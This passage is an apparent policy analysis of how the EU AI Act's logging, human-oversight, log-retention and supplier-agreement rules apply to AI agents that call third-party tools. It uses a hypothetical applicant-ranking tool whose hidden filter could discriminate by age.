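*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the European Union's AI Act handles this problem. The Act assigns duties mainly to model providers, who develop general-purpose models; system providers, who offer AI systems built on those models; and deployers, who use the systems under their own authority. The article argues that agents worsen the information gaps between these groups, because a model provider can't anticipate every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools. It also warns that responsibility works badly when it falls on people without practical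 control, as when software companies shift risk management onto their users.

The author of a tool doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups, though the Act does mention suppliers of tools.

### When the AI Act applies to an agent

The European Commission says that the AI Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover AI agents, which are not a separate category under the Act. The rules on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems that serve as safety components of regulated products or are intended for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education and employment.

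A quarterly sales report is not on that list, so these rules wouldn't require the company to keep even the one-line log. They probably would if the company used its assistant to shortlist job applicants. In a hypothetical example, the assistant calls a vendor's tool, `rank_applicants`, which fetches 1,000 applications, drops 80 that lack a graduation date, scores the rest and sends a shortlist to the hiring manager. Some older applicants leave that date out, so the filter could discriminate by age. The host application's log shows only one call and a list of names.

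The company could become the provider of this system without writing any software. Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access and disclose known limitations, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If it did specify this, the company would have a provider's duties but no right under this article to the information it needs to carry them out.

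A provider can't necessarily avoid these duties with a disclaimer. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials.

None of the high-risk rules discussed here applies yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates:

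| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the vendor replaced the filter inside `rank_applicants` in 2028, the provider might not know about the change, let alone whether it was significant.

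### Whether inner steps must be logged

The Act's logging rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification of the system, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

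The article doesn't mention tool calls or the steps inside them. It specifies what a log must include only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database checked, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A log containing only outer calls could easily lack the database and the matching input. No such list exists for recruitment systems.

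The purposes of the rule support logging the filter in `rank_applicants`. The rule covers risks to fundamental rights, and a step that removes 80 applicants for a missing date is an obvious place to look for discrimination. A log that couldn't reveal this step would do little to help identify that risk. The rule also refers to substantial modifications, which gives the provider a reason to record the version of each inner step.

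Article 12, however, requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, not a complete trace. A provider could reasonably argue that one entry showing 1,000 applications received and 920 scored is enough to alert a reviewer. It could also reasonably argue that a tool on someone else's server is outside its AI system, although the Act's wording on suppliers refers to tools "used or integrated in" such a system.

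The more convincing reading is that Article 12 requires a record of an inner step only when the step matters for one of the three purposes. Under that reading, the filter needs a record, but a step that formats the shortlist probably doesn't. The article's text also leaves room for a narrower reading.

### What human oversight requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It does not require a person to approve every action. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

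A hiring manager who received only the shortlist would struggle to tell that 80 applications were missing. The provider could address this by documenting the filter and showing how many applications it removed, without exposing every step.

Stopping the tool is harder. The article calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". If the manager stopped `rank_applicants` halfway, the host application could stop waiting for the result, but the vendor's server might still send the shortlist. The provider would need a tool that supports cancellation or sends the list in a separate call.

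Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, but awareness alone won't make someone read the 200th request of the month. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that relied on whichever employee happened to click "Allow" would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

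### Logs under someone's control

Article 19, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs "under their control", a phrase that neither article defines.

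datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* reads this as a shared duty, in which the provider and the deployer each keep the logs they control. For `rank_applicants`, that would work out roughly as follows:

| Record | Who holds it | Duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer calls, on the company's own servers | The company, as deployer | Article 26(6) |
| Outer calls, on the servers of the assistant's provider | The provider | Article 19 |
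| Inner steps, on the tool vendor's server | The vendor | Neither article binds the vendor directly |
| Inner steps that nobody recorded | Nobody | Nothing to keep, though the system may fall short of Article 12 |

The vendor's log is the difficult case. On a narrow reading, a company controls only the logs it holds or can retrieve itself. The vendor could then delete its record of the inner steps after 30 days without the provider or the deployer breaching the duty to keep logs. An applicant who complained in the third month would find only a record of the outer call.

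A broader reading would count logs that a provider has a contractual right to obtain. The provider would then have to request the vendor's record before it disappeared. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but it is awkward because only providers that had negotiated access to the vendor's logs would have a duty to keep them.

Under either reading, Articles 19 and 26(6) only require keeping logs that already exist. Article 12 governs what to record. If a provider uses a tool whose inner steps it can't record, saying that it has no logs to keep may not be enough to meet Article 12.

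### Agreements with tool suppliers

Article 25(4) offers the best way to close this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a tool for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by a European regulatory think tank, notes that the Act therefore reaches input suppliers as well as the operators of high-risk systems.

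The article doesn't specifically require suppliers to disclose inner steps. What the agreement must contain depends on the provider's other duties. If Article 12 requires a record of the filter, the provider needs that record or the means to produce it, and the agreement should cover it. For `rank_applicants`, useful terms might include:

- a list of inner steps, with a version number for each
- the number of applications entering and leaving any step that removes some
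- notice before the vendor changes a step
- records of the steps, kept for at least six months in a form that reveals later changes
- access to those records for the provider and the authorities

The July 2026 amendment made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines, which gives suppliers a stronger reason to negotiate. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but their use would be voluntary.

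The duty to have an agreement applies to providers and their suppliers. It does not directly cover a deployer that connects another vendor's tool to an assistant it has already bought. If that change counts as a substantial modification, the deployer becomes the provider and needs an agreement with the vendor. Otherwise, the tool might operate without one.

The Act also has an exception for third parties that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, the Act should encourage these developers to document their work but not hold them to the duties of other suppliers. A company that downloads such a tool and runs it itself can read the code and record every step, so the exception makes sense there. It makes less sense when a vendor runs open-source code as a paid service, because the customer can't check the server's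 code or read its logs. The exception refers to making tools accessible under an open licence, so it may not cover a hosted service that the vendor also sells.

Trade secrets could cause disputes. Article 25's clause protecting confidential business information refers to the paragraphs on original providers and product manufacturers, not the paragraph on tool suppliers, but suppliers can still rely on other trade secret laws. A supplier could often meet the provider's needs by disclosing the filter's rule and its counts while keeping its scoring formula secret.

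Official guidance may resolve some of these questions. In December 2025, the Commission said it would develop guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The amended Act calls for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. These articles cover logging, oversight and the deployer's duty to keep logs, but the list omits Article 19, which also uses the phrase "under their control".

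### Other rules and standards

Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to EU machinery law. These are to apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including Articles 12, 14 and 19. The maker of a factory robot controlled by an agent would therefore find its logging duties in machinery law, although the same uncertainty about inner steps may remain.

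The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long a company can keep a full record of `rank_applicants`, because the record would contain personal details of 1,000 people. The company could keep the step names, versions and counts for longer than the applications, but an auditor couldn't repeat the filter from the counts alone.

Raza and colleagues describe two standards that apply more widely. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, treats accountability and transparency as relevant at every stage of risk management. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, includes controls for transparency and documentation. Both can give a company a reason to keep better logs. However, Raza and colleagues point out that the explainability methods behind such frameworks were developed largely for static models rather than for agents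 that act through tools.

The Minimal Explanation Packet is a proposed standard record that would contain a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, hashes of the evidence, and the results of policy and fairness checks. It has not been tested in a deployed system. For `rank_applicants`, it would depend on the vendor's cooperation, because a packet with only the tool's outer inputs and outputs could list everyone on the shortlist without mentioning the 80 applicants who never received a score.
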